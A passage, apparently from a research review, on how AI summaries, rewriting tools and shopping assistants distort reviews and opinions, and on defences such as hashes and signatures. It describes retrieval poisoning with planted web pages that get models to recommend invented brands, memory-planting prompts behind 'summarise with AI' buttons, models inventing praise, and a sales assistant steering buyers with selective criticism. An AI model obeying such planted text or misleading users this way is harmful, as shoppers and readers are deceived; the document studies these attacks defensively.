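2. Another program judges whether each mention is positive or negative. Reviews that mention none of the themes have no influence on the result.
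3. A small language model turns the themes and their overall scores into a paragraph.

This method favours fake reviews, because people paid to praise a product they hardly know tend to write about the same general merits. In an archive of older reviews, those that Zhai and Ching classed as fake averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the rest. They were also more alike, with 50% falling into groups with a common theme, compared with 42% of the others.

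Zhai and Ching estimated how many reviews feed into the summary on Amazon's current pages by multiplying the number of themes by the average number of reviews per theme. The estimate was 74% of all reviews for products with suspicious reviews and 40% for other products. The true shares are probably lower, because this method counts a review twice if the review mentions two themes. Summaries for products with suspicious reviews were also more positive than the products' star ratings would predict.

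A seller could improve the summary of a kettle's reviews without editing the summary itself, by buying forty reviews that all praise "fast boiling". The software would easily group these into one theme, but it may not recognise a common theme in complaints from thirty unhappy customers who describe a burnt smell, a melted base or a lid too hot to hold.

Zhai and Ching call the bias unintended. They had to infer which products had fake reviews, partly from grades on RateBud, a site that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, and partly from whether Amazon was the seller. The differences between products sold by Amazon and those sold by others disappeared among expensive goods. This supports their explanation, because sellers usually refund buyers who post fake reviews, which makes such reviews costly for expensive goods. After Amazon introduced the summaries, products more likely to have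 fake reviews rose by around 20% in the sales rankings, while products sold by Amazon fell by around 10%.

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. They scored both with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total to a score between −1 and +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where guests most need an accurate summary.

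Part of that gap may come from the scoring. VADER's score levels off near 1 as positive words accumulate, so a summary with 12 points of praise and 2 of criticism would score about 0.93, and deleting the criticism would raise it only to 0.95. Criticism has more influence on the average of separate reviews, because each wholly negative review lowers it. A fair summary of a hotel with mixed reviews could therefore score higher than the reviews' average. The study covers one platform at one point in time, and it doesn't establish why the summaries are so positive.

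Another way to judge a summary is to count opinions instead of scoring its tone. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) describes asking people to list the distinct positive and negative opinions in a set of reviews, then work out what share of each kind the summary mentions. A summary that mentions three of five negative opinions covers 60% of them, and a fair summary covers about the same share of positive and negative opinions. This would expose a summary that left out most criticism. But if customers complained about the kettle overheating and about its lid, cord, colour and noise, a summary could cover 80% of the negative opinions and still omit the overheating.

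*SUMFORU* (2025), a paper on personalised review summaries, proposes fixed rules that search for safety keywords and always show the warnings, whatever the model writes. It also recommends running the summariser as an independent tool, such as a browser extension, in case platforms tune their own summarisers to increase sales. *First Impressions* (2026) suggests linking each claim in a summary to the reviews that support it and letting users report missing context. These links make invented claims easy to check, but they don't reveal complaints that the summary omits.

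### Fake reviews that attack competitors

Language models have made fake reviews cheap to write. Neither readers nor software can reliably identify AI-written reviews, so measuring how many people use the models for this is hard. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024 to study what happened when OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, which meant they didn't have to judge individual texts.

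Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can connect it to a real purchase or experience. Lerman and colleagues assumed that fakes would mostly be unverified, and compared the seven days before and after each of ten dates:

effect = (change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

Subtracting the change in verified reviews removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a week of delivery problems. The average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 percentage points. New models accounted for the effect, and lower prices did not.

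Lerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that firms use AI to attack competitors. A kettle maker could improve its position this way without praising its own product. They also acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, which would leave the attacks more visible.

The data fit other explanations too. A better model may make it easier for angry customers to write real complaints, and many genuine customers leave unverified reviews. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more closely, but found no significant change in similarity or length. The effect is very small, roughly three or four extra one-star reviews per thousand. The study can't measure how common AI-written reviews are, because its method detects only changes around the ten dates and misses fakes that Trustpilot had already deleted.

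### Altered pages and twelve models

Many shoppers ask a chatbot which product to buy, and the chatbot may search the web before answering. A seller can then influence the recommendation through web pages that are not on shopping sites. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested how often this would work.

1. They chose 225 types of product and service in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants.
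2. They ran a web search for each and saved the first ten usable pages.
3. In their saved copies of the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. The rest of the text, the web addresses and the order stayed the same.
4. They gave all ten pages to each of 12 models, asked for recommendations and checked whether the invented brand appeared in the answer.

The tests used saved copies, which kept the fake brands off the live web. On average, the models recommended the fake brand in 42.7% of cases, with rates ranging from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended fake brands about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

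Luo and Chen also compared three kinds of alteration on 75 of the product types.

| Change to the top three pages | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented article replaces the page | 78% | 24% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 100% (GLM-4.6V-Flash) |
| Invented brand name replaces the real one | 38% | 19% (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4) | 67% (Ministral 3) |
| Promotional passage added to the page | 25% | 0% (GPT-5.4) | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

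*How often models recommended the invented brand, from Luo and Chen.*

An added passage may have worked less well because the real brands were still on the page, or because it mentioned the invented brand less often than the other versions did. The test can't separate the two explanations.

The paper's title overstates the effect of a single page. In a smaller test of six models on digital products, Luo and Chen altered only the top page in the search results, and success ranged from 2% to 27%. The same alteration to a page further down worked only 1% to 4% of the time. The threat therefore depends heavily on whether a seller can get a page to the top of the results.

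In the control tests, an invented brand appeared in none of the 275 answers based on the original pages and in 5 of the 1,680 answers produced without any pages. In those 5, the name happened to match an ordinary Chinese phrase or an existing nickname. Answers that named the brand nearly always listed it among the numbered recommendations rather than warning people against it. The main test was in Chinese, but a smaller English version produced the same order of risk, with restaurants the most exposed and phones the least.

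That order reflects the models' existing knowledge of brands. Success was 82% for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers in the main test. In general, the attack worked less often in categories where the models agreed on which real brands to recommend when given no web pages. An unknown firm would find it much easier to enter a list of local restaurants or food supplements than to displace a famous phone.

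Some models also added praise that the altered pages did not contain. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended Langyu, an invented screen protector. Claude wrote that technical communities often recommended it, and DeepSeek wrote that user forums frequently named it as a first choice.

Simple defences did little good. Telling the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands raised the attack's average success rate by 10.5 percentage points, possibly because it drew attention to the invented name. Two filters that checked for agreement between sources or with the model's own knowledge removed at least 90% of the fakes, but also discarded about two thirds of the legitimate recommendations. Moving professionally edited pages to the top helped all six models tested, but reduced fake recommendations by only 17%.

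The experiment began with the altered pages already in the search results, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get them there. Luo and Chen cite evidence that some firms manage it. On 15 March 2026, China Central Television exposed businesses that planted fake reviews online and got a fake brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours.

An invented brand also has no past complaints to hide, whereas the kettle's maker would have to outweigh 30 genuine reports of overheating. Luo and Chen did not test whether altered pages can make a model leave out a real complaint.

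### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation means rewriting pages so that AI-generated answers are more likely to cite them. Its predecessor, search engine optimisation, tries to move pages up a list of results. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Judith Donath predicted in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024) that companies would pay specialists to shape AI answers in their favour. They mention the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who hid a note on a personal web page and briefly got Bing's chatbot to describe Riedl as an expert on time travel.

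Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, modelled what happens when suppliers keep rewriting their pages and an AI platform keeps adjusting its defences. In their model, each page gets a score:

score = β*q* − α*m* + *b*

Here *q* is the page's useful quality, *m* is how much manipulation it contains, and *b* covers everything else. The platform sets α, the penalty on manipulation, and β is the weight it gives to quality. Pages with higher scores receive a larger share of the citations. If two pages have equal scores, each gets half, and lowering one page's score by one point cuts its share to about 27%.

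The platform would like a large penalty α, but if the best pages are also the most heavily optimised, penalising them removes useful information from the answers. Xu and colleagues show that the platform's best penalty shrinks as quality and manipulation become more closely linked, and can reach zero. A penalty alone also gives suppliers no reason to add useful facts.

They then ran simulations in which one program rewrote product pages to win citations while the platform warned its model about manipulation. Over five rounds, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims and invented details. Both the pages and the answers based on them became worse than they had been without optimisation.

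Xu and colleagues propose rewarding facts as well as penalising manipulation. Their method compares a page with its earlier version and gives credit, up to a limit, for facts that the rewrite makes more prominent. In their earphones example, the rewrite earns credit for the eight-hour battery life, weight and sweat resistance, which the original page supports, but not for "expert-recommended" or "industry-leading". In tests with three sets of questions and three models, this method gave the best combined result for the platform and its suppliers every time, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 points. Removing suspicious pages altogether reduced suppliers' visibility about as much as it increased protection.

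The method relies on the earlier page being accurate. If the kettle's maker had always claimed that it "never overheats", moving that sentence to the top could earn credit. The credit also counts only the facts that a rewrite brings forward, so deleting a safety warning would not reduce it.

Even so, the distinction between bringing out facts and adding unsupported praise helps separate ordinary marketing from reputation laundering. The maker is doing ordinary marketing when it lists the kettle's capacity, power and guarantee under clear headings that a model can find. If the maker repairs the faulty thermostat and rewrites the page to say so, the new text describes a real improvement. The maker is laundering the kettle's reputation if it invents expert approval, presents an advertisement as an independent test or deletes a recall notice while the kettle still overheats.

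Leaving complaints off a sales page is harder to classify. Advertisers routinely do it, and shoppers expect it because they can see who wrote the page. But if an AI answer repeats the manufacturer's one-sided account without making the source clear, the answer looks like an independent judgement. The manufacturer may have done nothing unusual, in which case the service that wrote the answer bears much of the responsibility for misleading the shopper.

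### Instructions hidden behind a button

Some companies try to influence an assistant's future answers instead of a single recommendation. Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses doing this through website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it.

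Many assistants can store facts about a user between conversations, such as a preference for short answers. If an assistant also stores the instruction, this may affect advice the user asks for weeks later. If a visitor clicked such a button on the kettle maker's blog, the assistant might eventually recommend the kettle, with no visible connection to the blog. The reviews, the shop's summary and the maker's page would all be unchanged.

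Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One sold security products. The planted instruction in Grok about Musk and Trump came from inside the company that ran the chatbot, but an outsider can plant these requests with only one click from a user.

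These figures count attempts, not successes. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses money on bad investment advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has an interest in publicising the threat. Most assistants let users view and delete stored information, including planted instructions, but this helps only users who think to check.

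### Assistants that read reviews for the buyer

A traditional search gives shoppers a page of results to choose from, while a chatbot usually gives one answer with a few products and perhaps some links. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* warns that a single answer makes competing information harder to find, and that models have been trained on many phony reviews.

Potthast (2025) argues in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, a keynote published in SIGIR Forum, that direct answers often narrow people's view of the available products, even when everything in them is accurate. A citation lets readers check a statement, but it doesn't show which other sources the system discarded.

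Potthast's research group also tested advertisements blended into generated text. For example, a recipe told the cook to line the baking tray with a particular brand of foil. Only about a third of the participants recognised the advertising, and most had no complaints about how informative the texts were. When the researchers explained what they had done, some people were outraged and others didn't mind. Software was quite good at finding these advertisements, partly because models tended to insert them in predictable ways.

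A simulated sales conversation from the same line of research illustrates how selectively using genuine opinions can steer a buyer. An assistant offers a customer a Sony phone. When the customer asks about a OnePlus phone with a good battery, the assistant agrees that it might be a good choice but mentions criticism of its camera. The customer buys the Sony. Under its script, the assistant answers praise of an alternative with a negative opinion about a different feature, and such opinions can be found in product reviews for almost any phone.

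The researchers wanted to make sales assistants more realistic, and Potthast argues that such assistants should help customers instead of maximising a shop's profit. But a shop that put profit first could use the same technique to build an assistant that answers every question about the kettle with accurate quotations from satisfied customers and never mentions the overheating.

Shopping agents compare products for buyers and now read reviews in their place. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes Amazon's shopping assistant, formerly Rufus and now Alexa for Shopping, as an addition to the company's review summaries. A buyer who sees only an agent's recommendation is less likely to notice the kettle's 4.1 stars, or a one-star review with a photograph of a melted base, than one who glances at the product page. But an agent can read all 200 reviews, which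 few people would do, and one that reports them accurately might reveal the overheating sooner than the buyer would find it.

### Invented brands and real complaints

Most of the experiments use invented brands or simulated pages, so they can show that a method works under controlled conditions, but not how often companies use it or how much they gain. The studies of Amazon, TripAdvisor and Trustpilot cover real products and businesses, but the researchers had to infer causes from patterns in the data. None of these studies provides direct evidence that a platform deliberately rewrote genuine reviews.

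The experiments also provide more evidence about promotion than about concealment. To test concealment, researchers could start with a real product that has a known fault, save the reviews as customers post them, and later compare the saved copies with the shop's page, its summary and the answers of several assistants. Repeating the comparison for the shop's own products and for other companies' products that it sells could show whether complaints disappear more often when the shop has more to lose.

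## Experiments on what rewriting does to writers and readers

If an AI summary of a kettle's reviews leaves out complaints about overheating, someone may have arranged the omission, or the model may drop similar details from any text it summarizes. To tell which, we need to know how much models change meaning when nobody asks them to. It also matters whether readers notice, because an edit they spot and discount does little to help whoever made it.

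### Posts on contested topics

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts with a language model before dropping the feature in 2026. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a tool affects opinions. The researchers gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

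To measure any change, they needed a number for how strongly a text supports a position.

1. They started with texts that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against each topic.
2. Software turned each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then averaged the lists for each side.
3. A classifier compared a new text with the two averages and gave it a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).
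4. Five such classifiers scored every text, and the more accurate ones counted for more in the combined score.
5. The shift was the score of the rewritten post minus the score of the original.

The models tended to shift supporting and opposing posts in the same direction. Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards support on five of the six topics in a collection of Twitter posts and away from it on the sixth, atheism. The other models behaved similarly, except on a few topics where the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. If the models had only made every post more forceful, supporting posts would have become more supportive and opposing posts more opposed, and the two effects would have roughly cancelled out in a balanced sample.

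A model's stated opinions only partly predict how it will edit. The correlation between the two was moderate (*r* = 0.41), and atheism was an exception. The models' responses were favourable to atheism when they were asked about it, but their edits shifted posts against it. A company that checks its model for bias only by asking it questions could miss bias in its edits.

The classifiers are the weak point of the study. They were trained on human posts and may score a polished, upbeat style as support. Gemma 3 moved posts towards support on five topics, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a cheerful tone would explain more easily than a political slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be inaccurate and suggest repeating the test with human judges.

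They also added an ideological viewpoint to the models' instructions to check whether the scores respond to real differences in opinion. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the edits' push in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. An operator could apparently slant users' posts with a short addition to the system prompt.

### From one edit to a whole network

A small shift in one post may not matter much. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of social influence to work out what happens when many people's posts pass through the same tool. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and revises it repeatedly:

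next opinion = λ × own starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of what others appear to think

Here λ is the person's stubbornness, and the average gives more weight to people with more influence. The tool affects what others appear to think, because readers see the edited posts. In the simplest version,

apparent opinion = *m* × real opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

where ν is the opinion towards which the tool pulls every post, and *m* is how much of the writer's own opinion remains. The tool acts like an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes position.

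Suppose the average opinion is 0.45, the tool pulls towards 0.7, and *m* is 0.8. Editing everyone's posts once raises the average apparent opinion by 0.05. Readers then move slightly, write their next posts from the new position, and the tool edits those as well. If people are equally stubborn and each exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift is the one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

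With λ at 0.3, this factor is about 1.6, so the average opinion ends up about 0.08 higher. With λ at 0.6, the factor is about 0.6 and the average rises by only 0.03, so a network of stubborn people dampens the tool's bias instead of amplifying it.

The researchers also ran simulations on a network of real Twitter connections among about 80,000 users, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma 3. When 60% of users adopted the tool, the change in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This ratio can be large even when the change in opinion is modest. The simulation also assumed that adopters put every post through the tool and that readers take the result at face value. Nobody has yet observed the effect on a working platform.

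### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

In the same study, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature in public use. X lets readers click "Explain this post" to get background from Grok, whose makers publish the instructions it receives. The researchers ran those instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They made each request five times, and Grok produced three statements each time, which gave 1,170 statements.

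For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the writer's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated tests of the same posts, the researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The one that mattered asked for truthful insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, and its writer may not have had the subject in mind. Because a general instruction can slant text on a specific topic, it is hard to infer a motive from the slant.

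The test covers only one topic and uses posts from 2016. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each statement took. But the instructions were public and the researchers could change them, so they were able to find a probable cause, which most outside audits can't do.

### Essays about money and self-driving cars

People often let a model write texts much longer than a post. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write a substantial part of the essay.

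The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among those who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

Participants chose how much to use the model, so random assignment doesn't rule out other explanations for this difference. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people assigned to one group with all 45 assigned to the other would avoid this problem, though the effect would probably look smaller. The study also covers only one question, and a model judged which side each essay took.

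Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether asking a model for less help is safer. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with requests that ranged from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

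The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions, as measured on a map that places essays with similar meanings close together. The models' revisions changed the meaning more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked for only minimal or grammatical changes. Their minimal edits cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removed much of the first-person writing.

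In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason but kept the conclusion it had supported. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. In the edited version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but America is still not ready.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that such changes of conclusion are frequent, but give examples rather than a count. A long distance on the map doesn't establish that an essay's argument changed, since a change of style can also move it. The expert's comments may also have prompted changes beyond grammar, although the researchers report that the models' edits generally drifted further without the comments.

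Newer models still pull texts towards a common style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three models shifted each of 13 measures of style in the same direction as one another, including towards fewer contractions and first-person pronouns and a more varied vocabulary. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%.

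The rewrites stayed close to the originals in content, with average similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90 across the three models, but they used fewer words such as "because" and more abstract nouns such as "situation". In the sentence about *The Orchard Ledger*, "because" connects the ban to the police shooting at the miners, and a smoother sentence without that link would lose the reason for the ban. The same changes may be harmless in a story about a family quarrel.

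### Writers who disliked the changes and kept the text

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested whether writers catch such changes before publishing. They recruited 2,939 writers in the United Kingdom. In the main experiment, 1,501 of them rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they would use to explain their view.

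Participants edited the AI text only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred the AI text to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one on 29 attributes, from the clarity of the text to the writer's likely income. The ratings differed on all 29 when AI had helped. For example, the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and readers were more likely to think them highly educated. The researchers had also asked writers how acceptable they would find such changes.

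| How the AI text changed readers' impressions | Size of change, in points | Writers' acceptance, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer seems politically more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

*Selected results from Röttger and colleagues. An acceptance score of 50 means ambivalence.*

Röttger and colleagues tested whether the AI text expressed the writers' real views better than the writers could themselves. They compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. AI help still distorted the impressions when the model started from a finished paragraph, though less than when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

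Opinions became more extreme in Röttger's study, while the essays about money and happiness were neutral, probably because the models received different inputs. Röttger's writers had to take a position before the model built on it, but a heavy user in the essay study could give the model only the question. If so, whether the same kind of tool blurs or exaggerates an opinion may depend on whether the writer has stated one first.

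In a second experiment, 669 new writers did the same task, and most of them saw a warning about how AI tends to change a text. Some warnings mentioned changes that writers dislike, such as seeming more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. But the warnings described AI writing in general and didn't point to any altered sentence. A writer who saw that "perhaps" had disappeared from a line might well have put it back.

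The researchers then tried to fix the problem in the model. Telling it not to distort the writer's position had no statistically significant effect. Generating several versions and automatically choosing the one closest to the writer's apparent position cut the exaggeration by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, the more faithful versions also seemed less clear and less confident, so the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, which gives companies that compete for users little reason to use this method.

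### Trust and persuasion

To test whether these altered impressions affect behaviour, Röttger and colleagues recruited 8,798 more readers. In one test, 802 of them read paragraphs and decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to each author, who would supposedly receive triple the amount and could return some of it. They entrusted an average of 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. In the other test, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a political proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones.

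The effects on trust and persuasion were both larger where the AI text had changed readers' impressions most. In those cases, trust was 2.49 pence higher and persuasion was 2.87 points higher. Where the change was small, the AI text was no more persuasive than the human one.

Readers may have responded to better arguments, so the results do not show that distortion itself persuades people. The measure of distortion included improvements in clarity and information, and the AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the heavily changed pairs probably contained poorer originals. The tests also do not show whether anyone noticed the changes, because no reader compared an original with its AI version.

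Everyone involved also had little at stake, and people might read an AI draft more carefully when their reputation depends on it. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for such care among scientists who reviewed papers for ICLR, a major AI conference. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a human and another that detection software attributed to a model. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13, and commented less often on the paper's clarity. Some reviewers evidently submitted reviews that emphasized different things than their colleagues' did, although nobody knows what they would have written unaided.

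### Review summaries and the decision to buy

A model can change a text more when shortening it than when polishing it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

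For Amazon reviews, three of the models changed the sentiment label about 15% of the time, while Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, did so 34.5% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, and only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. By contrast, Quan and Shen found that summaries of TripAdvisor reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves.

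Some of the changes may be labelling errors. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and light weight, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled this review neutral and its summary negative. Many people would consider the summary fair, since the customer returned the tablet. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

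The same research group ran the test in which 70 people were far more willing to buy a product after reading AI summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how an ordinary summary affects sales. It is better evidence of what a seller could gain by picking the most flattering of many summaries.

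*First Impressions* comes closer to testing a deliberate edit. The researchers took Amazon's real summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags, and reversed every judgement by hand, such as changing fast autofocus to slow, while keeping the sentence structure. They showed 278 Americans a product description, then a summary and four real reviews in either order. After each step, participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy the product for a friend.

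| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.30 | +0.21 |
| Negative | −1.35 | −0.56 |

*Change in willingness to buy after reading the summary, in points, for a participant with an average earlier rating. Calculated from the coefficients in First Impressions.*

A summary had most influence when it came first, which is where Amazon puts it. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, perhaps partly because the product description had already made a good impression, leaving little room for improvement. For the kettle's maker, replacing a harsh summary with a glowing one at the top of the page would make a difference of about 1.65 points, the gap between the two rows. A rival who could do the reverse would gain just as much, which fits Amazon sellers' complaints about exaggerated criticism.

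When the summary and the real reviews disagreed, participants' views moved more towards the reviews, whichever they had read first. But the experiment showed participants the reviews, and shoppers who read only the summary would miss that correction.

Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27%. Several said they trusted people over AI, but a general distrust of AI summaries evidently doesn't stop a particular summary from influencing people.

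The edited summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are, and nobody spent their own money. The judgements in each summary were all positive or all negative, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of deleting a single complaint and leaving the rest alone.

### Drift as cover for an edit

An auditor looking for deliberate edits has to distinguish them from these unplanned changes. Suppose a summariser changes the tone of 15% of reviews without any tampering, roughly the rate for three of the models that Alessa and colleagues tested. If tampering changes the tone of one more review in every hundred, the rate rises to 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor would need about 20,000 summaries from the suspect service and as many from one without tampering. If the tampering is concentrated on one firm's products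 and raises their rate to 50%, about 25 summaries of those products' reviews from each service would be enough.

An auditor therefore does better to test narrow subjects where somebody has a motive to tamper than to sample a service at random. The auditor also needs the same model's output without the suspected instruction, as in the Grok test, because comparing a rewritten text only with its original measures drift and tampering together. Few companies publish enough for outsiders to produce that output.

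In the experiments, AI help made political writers seem less angry and removed much of the first-person wording from students' essays. If a censor uses a model to turn a furious eyewitness account into a calm report, the edit will be harder to detect than one that adds anger, because it resembles what the model already tends to do.

Drift also makes operators more believable when they blame the model for an edit, since there is now published evidence that models change meaning even when told to preserve it. But ordinary drift would not explain why a summariser omits complaints about one brand of kettle and keeps them for every other brand.

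### An experiment on deliberate censorship

None of these studies tested whether readers notice when someone deliberately removes a fact from a text and a model rewrites the text to hide the gap. The Grok test used a real company's instructions but had no readers. *First Impressions* involved readers and deliberate edits, but the edits reversed every opinion at once.

A direct test could use news articles about an invented country, so that participants would have no earlier knowledge and would not leave with false beliefs about a real one. Each article would contain one fact that its government would want to hide, such as the police shooting at the miners. The researchers would randomly give each participant one of four versions:

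- the original article
- a simplified version from a model with no other instruction
- a simplified version from the same model with a hidden instruction to leave out the shooting
- a notice that the article is unavailable

Participants would then answer questions about what happened and who was to blame, and say whether they thought anything was missing. The researchers would also record who opened a link to the original. The most important comparison is between the two simplified versions, because it separates the effect of the instruction to censor from changes in meaning that simplification can cause on its own. If 10% of readers opened the original after the honest version and 5% after the censored one, the researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

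The blocked version would test whether silent rewriting provokes less curiosity than an open ban. A separate group could compare original articles with simplified versions and try to identify which versions a model had been instructed to censor. Both missed censorship and false accusations would matter, because a method that catches most censored articles but also flags many honest summaries would be of little use to an auditor.

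## Signatures, archives and comparison with the original as defences

Readers who can compare an altered text with the author's version will often spot the edit quickly. Technical defences try to make that comparison possible by proving that a copy is exact, keeping dated copies, or searching two versions for differences. They work best when people read stored originals, less well when a rewriting layer changes the text before it reaches the screen, and least well when a model writes each answer from scratch.

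### Hashes and signatures

A newspaper can publish the hash of an article so that readers' software can check the copies it receives. Suppose the article has two sentences: "Police shot at the striking miners and killed three. The ministry called it an accident."

| What reaches the reader | Kind of change | Same hash? |
|---|---|---|
| Police shot at the striking miners and killed three. The ministry called it an accident. | None | Yes |
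| Police shot at the striking miners and injured three. The ministry called it an accident. | One word falsified | No |
| La policía disparó contra los mineros en huelga y mató a tres. El ministerio lo calificó de accidente. | Honest translation | No |
| Police killed three striking miners, which the ministry called an accident. | Honest summary | No |
| Three miners died in what the ministry called an accident. | Censored summary | No |

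SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Changing one word of an article flips about half of those bits, and so does replacing the whole article. A reader who compares a text's hash with the original's can therefore tell whether the text has changed, but not by how much.

A digital signature also identifies whoever approved the text. If the newspaper signs the hash, a delivery network can't swap "killed" for "injured" without invalidating the signature. The newspaper can still make the swap itself and sign the new version. Puffin could likewise have signed its revised Roald Dahl e-books, and a device that checked signatures would have accepted them. If Clarissa Aykroyd's device had kept a signed copy of the old *Matilda*, she could still have proved what the earlier wording was.

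Readers also need to get the hash, or the key for checking the signature, from a source that the editor doesn't control. A host that supplies the page and its hash can change both.

A rewriting layer such as WebPerceptor escapes the check because it changes the words after the file has arrived. Checking the words on the screen would catch this, but only if the checking program is independent of the rewriting program.

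If a chatbot's operator signed every answer, a user could later prove what the chatbot had written, though not what it had left out.

### The C2PA standard and plain text

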